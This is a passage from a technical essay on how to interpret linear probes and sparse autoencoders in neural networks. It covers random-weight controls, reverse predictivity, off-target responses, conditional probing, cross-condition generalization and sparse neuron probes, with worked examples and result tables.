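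Another explanation is that XORs appear by chance in any large nonlinear network. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within LLaMA's matrices, and took the results as evidence against it. However, the shuffled network is a weak control, because random layers can only combine the speaker's name with negation if both have already reached the probed position in a readable form, and shuffling may prevent that. In a simulation, someone else passed clean features through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, and could read XORs when the inputs contained duplicates of the features.

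The XORs could also be a by-product of useful computation. A network might learn many features related to particular combinations, such as "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", and a probe could add up weak evidence from all of them. Marks thought this explanation the most likely, but noted that it would take surprisingly many such features, or a few with very little noise. Others suggested that a network might compute many combinations early, before it is clear which ones later layers will need. Negation is a plausible case, because whether a negated sentence is true is an XOR. But usefulness is a less convincing explanation for XORs such as "contains 'true'" with "contains 'banana'", which probes could also read.

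In one attempt to reproduce the result on a different model, probes scored above 90% on the separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR. A probe that detects whether either feature is present would score 75% if the four combinations were equally common, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which can happen when a small balanced dataset is split in two. If statements about India are true more often than average in the training half, they must be true less often in the test half, and a probe that learned the training pattern will do worse than chance.

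The debate did not settle which explanation is right. A fully random network has no learned features to combine, so its score can understate how much a probe can read by accident from a trained one. A better control would keep the trained layers up to some point, randomise only the next one, and test whether XORs become as easy to read as in the trained network.

### Predicting the activations from the property

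Because random features can support accurate probes, Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measures that apply to a set of known factors z, such as the positions of the objects in an image.

**Reverse predictivity** turns the regression around and predicts the activations from the factors:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − (Az + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here A and μ give the best linear fit. Suppose two of a layer's 100 dimensions each hold one factor, the other 98 hold unrelated information, and all have the same variance. The ordinary, or forward, R² is 1 because a probe can read both factors exactly. The reverse R² is 0.02 because the factors account for 2% of the variance. With r independent factors, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the r leading principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report it as a fraction of that maximum.

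**Spectral concentration** measures how closely the factors align with the r leading principal components, regardless of how much variance those components carry. The researcher rescales the components to equal variance, then averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains.

To test **transfer across conditions**, researchers fit the probe in one setting and evaluate it in another, such as a different drawing style. Neuroscientists have used similar tests on brain recordings.

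Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures in a simulation with two factors, which they passed through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. With random weights, the network's forward R² reached about 1 at a width of roughly 100, while its reverse R² stayed near 0.2. Networks trained to output the factors also had a forward R² of 1, but at a width of 1,024 their reverse R² was 0.99 with strong weight decay and 0.78 without it. Spectral concentration was less reliable at that width, where even the random network scored 0.71.

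The main experiment on DINOv3 used 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and American West. Each scene had 12 position coordinates for four people and two animals. The table gives results for the model's 768-number summary of each image.

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², same penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalties | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
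| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training made a large difference on all of these measures, but the factors still account for less than a fifth of the variance, which is about a third of the ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies between a random feature map and a representation organised around the positions.

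The result looks less impressive when compared with a raw-pixel baseline. A linear probe fitted to the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than for the trained model. The pixels also reached 0.42 of their reverse ceiling, compared with 0.31 for DINOv3's summary vector. The positions were already linearly readable in the input, so training did not make them readable. The random network lost much of that information or made it harder to read, and the trained network preserved more of it. Anyone claiming that a network constructed a property should therefore also probe the input.

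The random network sometimes has a higher reverse R² than the trained one. On dSprites, a standard set of simple shape images, reverse R² was 0.61 for random weights and 0.09 for trained DINOv3, although the trained model had the higher forward R² (0.42 against 0.16). On 3D Shapes, another standard set, reverse R² was 0.67 for random weights and 0.11 for DINOv3, with forward R² tied at 0.96. These images contain a single object on a plain background, so position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. A random network whose outputs stay close to its input can therefore score highly without learning anything. The difference on 3D Shapes also changed sign when hue was represented as a plain number instead of a point on a circle.

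Kutluozen and colleagues regard transfer between styles as their strongest evidence that training did more than enrich the features. It is less convincing across models. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the correlation was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random weights.

The first two measures have a more basic limitation for features in superposition, which Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. Both depend on variance, so they give too low a score to features that are rare or stored along low-variance directions. In the earlier example with 100,000 equally common features in 1,000 dimensions, each feature accounts for 0.001% of the variance. Its reverse R² is therefore 0.00001, with a maximum possible value of about 0.001, even though a probe along its direction has an AUROC of about 0.987. A low reverse score is evidence that a property does not dominate a layer,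 but not that the layer lacks the feature. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest transfer tests or a sparse autoencoder for such features.

### What a gap over random weights supports

Board games offer a useful test because the researcher knows the full state of the board after every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned from chess and Othello transcripts and, as a control, on models with random weights. According to their summary, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the latents from the trained models matched properties of the board substantially better than those from the random-weight models.

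That gap is good evidence that training made board properties easier to find, but an average over many properties can hide some that a probe could predict without the network learning anything. Players usually keep the right to castle until they move the king or a rook, so the length of the transcript is a good predictor of whether they still have it. If the right still exists in 80% of the positions, always answering "yes" has an F1 score of 0.89. Many pieces also stay on their starting squares for much of a game, and a probe can learn the starting position without any help from the network. Leaving out the squares that have not changed since the start would remove this advantage. The random-weights score for each property would show where such shortcuts matter.

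If a probe is more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one, with tuned penalties and across several seeds, then training made the property easier for that probe to decode with that amount of data. Training may have made many other properties easier to decode too, so the gap does not show that the network was trained to represent this one. The probe may also have found the direction of another feature that usually occurs with the property, which could produce the same gap.

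The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. On 3D Shapes, forward R² was 0.96 with and without training, so training had little room to improve it. The trained network may represent those factors very well, but we can't tell from the score whether training contributed. Harder test data or fewer labels might reveal a difference, as they did for the LSTMs.

Even a large gap over random weights does not show that the trained network uses the property. Hänni and colleagues warn that a trained network may contain many combinations of features that a probe can read but no later layer needs. These combinations could show a large gap just because the features they combine are learned.

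## Separating the target from features that occur with it

Comparisons with random labels or random weights can't show that a probe is reading a learned feature other than its target. Suppose a layer stores whether a sentence contains accented letters, and nothing else about whether it is in French. If 90% of the French sentences have accents and 10% of the others do, a probe for French can be 90% accurate. Accents don't help the probe learn random labels, so its selectivity can be high. If the network learned to detect accents during training, the probe will also do better on it than on an untrained copy. The researcher has to vary accents and language separately to detect the mistake.

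### Two features that occur together

Let feature 1 be the target, which is present in half of the inputs. Feature 2 is present in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and all other features are equally common in both classes. The numbers in this example come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

The simplest probe direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

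v = w₁ + (0.9 − 0.1)w₂ = w₁ + 0.8w₂

When only the target changes, the probe's output moves by v · w₁, the on-target response. When only feature 2 changes, it moves by v · w₂, the off-target response. If w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and have length 1, the two responses are 1 and 0.8. If they have length 1 but their cosine is 0.3, the responses are 1.24 and 1.10, so the off-target response is 0.89 of the on-target one.

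If the researcher balances the data so that feature 2 is equally common in both classes, v becomes w₁ and the ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.3. Balancing removes the effect of the correlation but not the overlap between the directions.

A fitted regression can correct for both, at least in the ideal case. With only these two features and no noise, least squares finds a v for which v · w₂ = 0. With orthogonal directions and noise of standard deviation s in every direction, the ratio of off-target to on-target response is

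0.8 · s² / (s² + 0.09)

where 0.09 is the variance that remains in the target once feature 2 is known. The ratio is 0 without noise and approaches 0.8 as the noise grows, because feature 2 becomes more useful as evidence when the target itself is hard to read.

The next table uses s = 0.3, which is close to the cross-talk in the earlier thousand-dimensional example.

| Probe | Off-target ratio | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy when only one of the two features is present |
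|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.8 | 95.2% | 60.3% |
| Least-squares regression | 0.4 | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| Target's own direction | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The cleanest and least clean probes have the same held-out accuracy. The regression has the highest accuracy because it gains 1.7 points by using feature 2.

A ridge penalty has the same effect on the weights as extra noise in every direction, so a stronger penalty pushes the regression towards the difference of means. Weight decay raised selectivity in the 2019 control-task experiments, but it could also make a probe rely more on features that occur with the target.

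No regression can separate the target from a feature that always occurs with it in the training data. Regression also cannot remove all cross-talk if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help with either problem.

### An off-target response table

A researcher with probes for several properties can measure how much each one responds to the others:

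1. For each property, make pairs of inputs that differ in that property and in as little else as possible.
2. Run both inputs through the network and record how much every probe's output changes. Use the output before σ turns it into a probability, because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move.
3. Average the changes over the pairs. Report the average absolute change too, since positive and negative changes can cancel.
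4. Put the probes in the rows and the properties in the columns, and divide each row by the probe's response to its own property.

For a clean set of probes, the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. In a toy model, where h is exactly the sum of feature directions, the entry for probe i and feature j is vᵢ · wⱼ before the division. The table is then the matrix M = VᵀW, where V holds the probe directions and W the feature directions. Shi and colleagues use this matrix to analyse linear readouts. If each probe uses its feature's own direction, M contains the inner products of the feature directions, such as those given earlier for the pentagon.

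In a real network, nobody knows W, and the researcher edits the text instead of the feature values. For example, removing the accents from a French sentence also introduces spelling mistakes. The network may also use accents as evidence of French, so that their presence increases the activation along the French direction. Even a perfect probe for the network's French feature would then respond to accents, so a nonzero entry does not always mean the probe is flawed.

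*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler off-target check. A probe for grammaticality was better than the model's own sentence probabilities at judging grammar, but substantially worse at judging whether a sentence was plausible. This is good evidence that the probe does not mainly detect plausibility. However, it could do worse than sentence probabilities on plausibility and still be above chance, so it may still respond to plausibility to some extent.

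### Using a feature the probe does not need

In the noisy example, feature 2 made the regression more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use another feature even when the target's own features already allow 100% accuracy. Their result has several conditions:

- The network is frozen, its activations are centred on zero, and the target and the other features occupy separate coordinates.
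- The target's coordinates alone are enough for a linear probe to separate the two classes perfectly.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of a clean probe, the other coordinates also separate the classes.

The proof starts with the clean probe and adds a small weight on the other coordinates. This moves all of the nearest examples further from the boundary, and the remaining examples are already far enough away that the small change does not reduce the margin. The margin therefore grows, so the clean probe did not have the largest margin.

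Four made-up examples show how large the effect can be. Each has a target coordinate followed by another coordinate. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate always matches the class, and the second coordinate is uncorrelated with the class. A clean probe has a margin of 1, but a probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. This probe's off-target response is as large as its on-target response, even though the data are balanced overall, because the second coordinate's sign matches the class on the two examples nearest the clean probe's boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The difference of class means is clean here, although it was the worst choice in the previous example.

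The theorem proves that the other weights are not zero even when a probe has perfect accuracy. They could be tiny, though, so the theorem does not show that the problem is usually serious. Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely, but researchers often stop earlier or penalise large weights. The theorem's setting also differs from superposition, where features don't have separate coordinates.

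Their experiments suggest that the effect can be large in practice. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions without using negation words, then repeatedly trained probes for negation and deleted the probes' directions. Deleting them should not have affected the classifier, but the classifier eventually fell to chance when negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data. This did not happen when the two were uncorrelated.

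Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score for cases where the researcher cannot edit the inputs:

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

A is the accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on those same examples. The clean classifier is trained on data in which the other property never varies. In the noisy two-feature example, the score ψ is 0.37 for the difference of means and 0.14 for the regression. On synthetic text, where Kumar and colleagues could edit the other property directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in the classifier's prediction.

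### What a layer adds to a baseline

If the researcher can measure the competing feature directly, they can also test what information the layer adds to it. The usual method is to train one probe on the layer and another on the competing feature, such as the word's identity, as a baseline, then subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt et al. (2021) object in *Conditional probing* that this penalises a layer for lacking information that the baseline already has.

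Suppose that a word's identity determines a two-valued tag for 90% of words, and the layer holds the tag only for the other 10%. If both values are equally common, the baseline leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty per word and the layer leaves 0.9. Subtracting the layer's uncertainty from the baseline's gives the layer a score of −0.8 bits, even though it holds exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

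Conditional probing gives one probe both the baseline B and the activations R, and gives the other probe B and a vector of zeros. If performance is measured by cross-entropy, the difference estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

H_V is again the lowest loss that a permitted probe can achieve. In the example, the layer now scores 0.1 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit ELMo's layers, with the word vectors beneath them as the baseline. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still has more usable information, but half of the original gap came from information in the word vectors that the second layer had partly lost. This comparison is much more direct than comparing selectivities, which had favoured the second layer.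 In RoBERTa, a later language model, part-of-speech information that the input layer lacks also lasts into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggests. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trends across layers.

The baseline can also be the feature that occurs with the target. In the earlier example, knowing feature 2 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the target, so a layer that stores only feature 2 adds nothing, and a layer from which the target can be read perfectly adds 0.47 bits. The researcher's labels for feature 2 have to be accurate, because a layer that stores only feature 2, but without the labels' errors, will appear to add information about the target.

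Conditioning can also uncover a feature hidden by cross-talk. On the neuron h = f₁ − 2f₂, a linear probe for f₁ was no better than chance because f₂ cancelled the effect of f₁. A probe that also receives f₂ can calculate f₁ = h + 2f₂ exactly, a gain of 0.81 bits. But the researcher gives the probe the true value of f₂, which the network's later layers may not have.

### Baselines from the text itself

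Some competing features are so simple that a classifier can find them without running the network. Braun measured how well such a classifier could separate benchmark examples that a model might have seen in training from those it had not. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that splits Wikipedia texts by date, the classifier scored a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. A high probe score there could therefore come entirely from differences in topic and vocabulary. On two parts of the Pile, a large text collection with its own training and validation sets, the classifier scored 0.49 to 0.52, close to chance, so those sets are a much fairer test.

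Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's can produce false positives. In Braun's simulations with nothing to detect, the false-positive rate was 3% when the surface classifier had 96 features, the same number as the simulated layer, but 99% when it had 1,200. The larger classifier was harder to fit with a few hundred examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which made the layer seem to add more. Braun instead compared how probe accuracy changed from layer to layer, which cancels the surface classifier's score. None of the tests on real models established contamination, even for a model whose training data included some of the questions 50 times.

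Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case where the target cannot be separated from a surface feature. They probed the language model Qwen3-14B for whether a task required deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). Each kind of reasoning had 250 tasks, all drawn from its own dataset. The probe was 100% accurate, but a probe for the dataset would necessarily score the same, because both sets of labels grouped the tasks in the same way.

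They then used regression to remove the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the original score came entirely from format. The drop is weak evidence for this, because removing the dataset's identity makes the average activations of the three classes almost equal, whatever those activations contain. A linear probe would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly.

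Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and leave to future work a test that removes only option count and response length. Their other checks are inconclusive. When they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, the probe was still almost perfect, so option count alone cannot explain its accuracy. They also report that a classifier using only option count scored 33.3%. But option count identifies every abductive task, so such a classifier could reach 66.7% by guessing between the other two kinds.

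The experiment still gives good reason not to trust the 100% score, because the probe could achieve it by detecting either the dataset or the kind of reasoning. A better design would use several datasets for each kind of reasoning and test the probe on datasets left out of its training.

### Testing on conditions the probe has not seen

Neuroscientists use a systematic version of this test. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys during a task with eight conditions, one for each combination of three binary properties: the context (which of two hidden sets of rules applied), the correct action and whether that action earned a reward.

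In ordinary cross-validation, a decoder trains and tests on different trials from the same eight conditions. Cross-condition generalization performance, or CCGP, is decoding accuracy on conditions left out of training entirely. To measure it for context, the researcher trains a linear decoder on three of the four conditions in each context and tests it on the remaining two. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose those two, and CCGP is the average accuracy over all of them.

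Ordinary decoding accuracy and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) can differ greatly. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, shortly after the monkey saw an image, ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate but CCGP was at chance. In another part, before the response to the image began, decoding was equally accurate and CCGP was about 80%.

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) needs its own null model. Bernardi and colleagues used two, and tested CCGP against the second. The first shuffles the condition labels across trials separately for each neuron. This destroys almost all the information about the conditions, including the information a decoder needs to read context at all, so a CCGP score above this null does not show that context has a consistent direction. The second moves each condition's cloud of activations to a random position, while preserving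 the total variance between conditions and much of the noise within each one. A decoder can typically still tell the contexts apart, but a boundary learned from some conditions has no systematic relation to the others. This model also accounts for the wide variation in chance scores, which occurs because a whole left-out condition can land on the right or wrong side of the boundary by luck.

They also tested the measure on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear decoder could read all 35 accurately from the last hidden layer, so ordinary decoding could not have identified the two divisions the network had learned to output. Only those two had a CCGP significantly above the second null model.

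Decoding and CCGP differ partly because of what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, meaning that a neuron responds to more than one property. If the neuron simply adds its responses, like the rotated polysemantic neurons described earlier, the selectivity is linear and CCGP can remain high. It is nonlinear if the response to one property depends on another. For two properties a and b, each either +1 or −1, the activations might be

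h = a·w₁ + b·w₂ + λ·ab·u

where w₁, w₂ and u are orthogonal, have length 1, and λ is the strength of the interaction. As with the interaction described earlier, a probe can read the XOR from u, so nonlinear mixing increases the number of things it can decode. But a probe trained to read a only when b = +1 learns the direction w₁ + λu. When b = −1, the interaction changes sign, and the signal shrinks from 1 + λ² to 1 − λ². With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, the accuracies are:

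| λ | Reading a, trained on all conditions | Reading the XOR, trained on all conditions | Reading a under the unseen value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |

A moderate interaction makes the XOR fairly easy to read while reducing generalization only slightly. Bernardi and colleagues found this balance in the monkeys. Most of the 35 possible divisions of the conditions were decodable in all three brain areas, and context had a high CCGP in all three before the image appeared.

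Overlapping directions can lower CCGP even when the features don't interact. In the earlier example, features are either present or absent, with a cosine of 0.3 between their directions and noise of 0.3. A probe trained only on inputs without feature 2 has the right direction, w₁, and is 95% accurate on them. When feature 2 is present, every output rises by 0.3, and accuracy falls to 87% because the threshold is now too low. The AUROC among inputs with feature 2 is the same as among those without it, so reporting AUROC next to CCGP helps distinguish a shifted threshold from a wrong direction.

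Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses the same eight-condition design with 16 splits. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tests them on others. Many probes transferred, but accuracy was on average 14.0% higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena at the critical words, and 6.64% higher at the end of the sentence. This suggests that the probes combine a general signal with cues specific to each phenomenon. Kutluozen and colleagues ran a related test when they measured transfer between drawing styles.

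CCGP controls only for the properties that define the conditions. If the French sentences were longer than the others in every condition, a probe that read only sentence length could still have a high CCGP.

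## Choosing how many neurons or latents the probe may read

The probes described so far could read every neuron in a layer. Researchers often limit a probe to a few neurons, partly because a small probe can memorise less and partly because they want to know where in the layer a property is stored. But a probe that reads only one polysemantic neuron can't use other neurons to cancel out the other features that neuron responds to.

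### Scoring neurons one at a time

The class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), can make a neuron look more specialised than it is. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes, and one neuron's activity is 4 for dogs, 4 for cars and 0 for everything else. The highest class mean (μ_max) is 4, the mean over the other nine classes (μ_rest) is 4/9, and the index is 0.80. With a hundred classes instead of ten, the index rises to 0.98, but a probe for dogs that read only this neuron would still have a precision of 50%, because half of the images that activate it show cars.

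The index can also be too low. A neuron whose activity is 1 for the first class, 2 for the second and so on up to 10 identifies every class exactly, but its index is only (10 − 5) / (10 + 5) = 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which is high for such neurons, and got similar results.

Those experiments tested whether selective neurons matter to the network by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

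However, removing single neurons can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that if several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm even if the information is essential. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that removed many neurons together and found selectivity mildly beneficial.

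Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead, adding the network's average selectivity index to the loss with a weight that could either reward or penalize selectivity. Penalizing it raised the accuracy of one image classifier by over 2%. In another, they cut the average index by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, and accuracy changed by only 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked whether selectivity had simply shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons, and it seems it had not.

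This is much better evidence than removing single neurons that a network can do without selective neurons. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters in the first epochs of training. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) directly compared the neurons that linear probes pick out in image classifiers with those whose removal does damage, and found only a weak relationship.

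### Sparse probes

A sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for over 100 features on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed the neurons in each layer's MLP, just after its nonlinear function. This function acts on each neuron separately, so features interfere less if each has its own neuron. The residual stream has no such function, so there is little reason to expect its features to line up with single coordinates.

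The procedure is:

1. Choose k neurons. A layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons and about 300 trillion possible sets of five, so nobody can try them all. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their mean activity differs between inputs with and without the feature, and take the top k.
2. Train a logistic regression that reads only those neurons.
3. Measure its F1 score on held-out data.
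4. Repeat for other values of k. Gurnee and colleagues went from 256 down to 1, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights and retraining the probe.

A high score at k = 1 means that one neuron is enough to separate the feature from the negative examples in the dataset. A score that is low at k = 1 and rises with k is harder to read, because it has at least three possible causes:

- The features overlap, and the probe needs several polysemantic neurons to tell them apart.
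- The feature directions are orthogonal but rotated away from the neurons. In the earlier example with a 45-degree rotation, if each feature is independently present in half of the inputs, a probe that reads one neuron is at most 75% accurate and a probe that reads both is always right.
- The property is a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. Three neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would produce a low score at k = 1 and a high score at k = 3.

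A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Checking which neurons are active together can help. For instance, if the network represents "athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport, only one of those neurons should be active for any given athlete.

On some tasks, accuracy keeps rising as the probe reads many more neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether statements of fact had true or false endings, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy reached 90% only at about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that the large probe had found traces of an unexpected ending rather than a feature for falsehood.

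Precision and recall also help interpret a single neuron. High recall with low precision suggests the neuron responds to something broader than the target, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text. But both depend on the negative examples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which are rare among randomly chosen negatives.

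### Compound words and the French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition using 21 phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 texts ending with the phrase, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending with a different word followed by its second word.

Many single neurons separated a phrase from these negatives almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of the 20 places in 10 billion tokens where this neuron was most active, 16 were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 places would have badly misjudged what the neuron responds to.

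Adding up the activations of three polysemantic neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample. This could work because the neurons have few other phrases in common. Suppose each neuron responds to "social security" and 999 other phrases chosen at random from a million. The second neuron would then respond to only about one of the first neuron's other 999 phrases, and the chance that all three share another phrase is about one in a thousand.

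Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions look about as coherent as real neurons, which raises a worry about all such results. Gurnee and colleagues tested this for the compound words by comparing the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random combinations of neurons, and found that the real neurons were more predictive. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerned coordinates of the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect neurons to be special. The comparison shows why a claim about a single neuron needs random directions as a baseline.

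Other neurons seemed to respond to just one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only for French text, French names and similar words in other languages. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. This is consistent with the larger model spreading the same information over more neurons, but two models are not enough to establish this. Removing neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect.

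The study is strong evidence that polysemantic neurons exist and that a few of them together can identify a phrase. Although it is often cited as a demonstration of superposition in real language models, it does not show that any layer holds more features than neurons. Showing that directly would require identifying more features than the layer has neurons, and the study probed for just over 100 features in layers with at least 2,048 neurons.

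The case for more features than neurons rests on an argument that I find plausible, rather than on a measurement. GPT-3 can probably recognise the names of more people than it has neurons (roughly five million), and recognising a name takes some nonlinear step because each name spans several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights and negative biases in early layers, as an idealised model of superposition predicts, but they call this evidence suggestive because other things could produce the same pattern.

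### A good ranking or a good classifier

Antverg and Belinkov (2022) warned in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that a sparse probe's score depends on both how well the ranking chose the neurons and how well the classifier uses them. Suppose method A scores 90% and method B scores 85%, but A has a better classifier. If B's neurons score 93% with A's classifier, B has the better ranking. Testing every ranking with the same classifier avoids this problem, and including a random ranking provides a baseline.

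Gurnee and colleagues did both. The table shows some of their F1 scores, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a full probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

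The difference in means is almost as good as the search, which takes about 180 times as long. The search guarantees the best set only if it finishes, and it often reached its one-minute limit before finishing. The ranking by weights is the worst of the three methods at k = 1 and the best at k = 8, so which method is best can depend on k.

The random row is the most useful one for interpreting a probe. Choosing neurons by their means beats choosing at random by 26 points at k = 1 but by only 13.5 at k = 8. Eight random neurons already reach 0.755, so a score of 0.89 from eight chosen neurons is weaker evidence that those eight are special than it seems. Even the random scores may be inflated, because the researchers first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in means. If the random neurons came from this shortlist, truly random ones would do worse.

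### Latents as the units

Sparse autoencoders are meant to replace shared neurons with latents that each stand for one feature. If they work, a probe that reads one latent should succeed where a probe that reads one neuron fails.

The standard test of this is the sparse probing measure in SAEBench, a set of eight measures that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025 and applied to more than 200 dictionaries. It ranks latents by their difference in means, trains a probe on the top one, two or five, and averages accuracy over five datasets on topics such as language and profession. Shi and colleagues report that latents scored higher than neurons, principal components and single coordinates of the residual stream. A later version uses 113 datasets and chooses the probe's regularization by cross-validation.

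Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the scores for two published dictionaries, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000, both for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Latents read | 5 datasets, 16,000 | 5 datasets, 65,000 | 113 datasets, 16,000 | 113 datasets, 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.780 |
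| 5 | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.806 | 0.800 |

The smaller dictionary looks clearly better on five datasets, but the difference at k = 1 disappears on 113 datasets. In splitting, which does occur, a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones, so that no single latent covers the whole property. Splitting could contribute to the difference on the five datasets, but the choice of datasets probably mattered more.

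Outperforming single neurons is also a weak test. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who assembled the 113 datasets, compared probes on latents with ordinary logistic regression on the full activations in four conditions where latents might be expected to help: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, the probes on latents did worse on average in all four, though they did better on some individual datasets. On the chess model described earlier, single latents scored 0.48 on average at classifying properties of the board, and linear probes scored 0.98.

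Anyone who only wants to detect a property should therefore start with logistic regression. Latents could still help identify which part of the representation carries the property, but only if they correspond to something the network learned.

### Dictionaries with random parts

One control is to train a dictionary on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers and still found latents that appeared interpretable. This can happen because a random network's activations contain enough information to identify which word is present, and a latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe.

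The control is more informative for properties that require some computation. On chess, the average score of single latents fell from 0.48 for the trained network to 0.11 for a random one. A second measure, of how well high-precision latents reconstruct the board, fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the dictionary random instead. The dictionary's directions form the decoder, which turns the encoder's latents back into activations. They tried three versions:

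- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, and training adjusts only its thresholds and the decoder.

These are the results for one type of dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents:

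| Version | Variance explained | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
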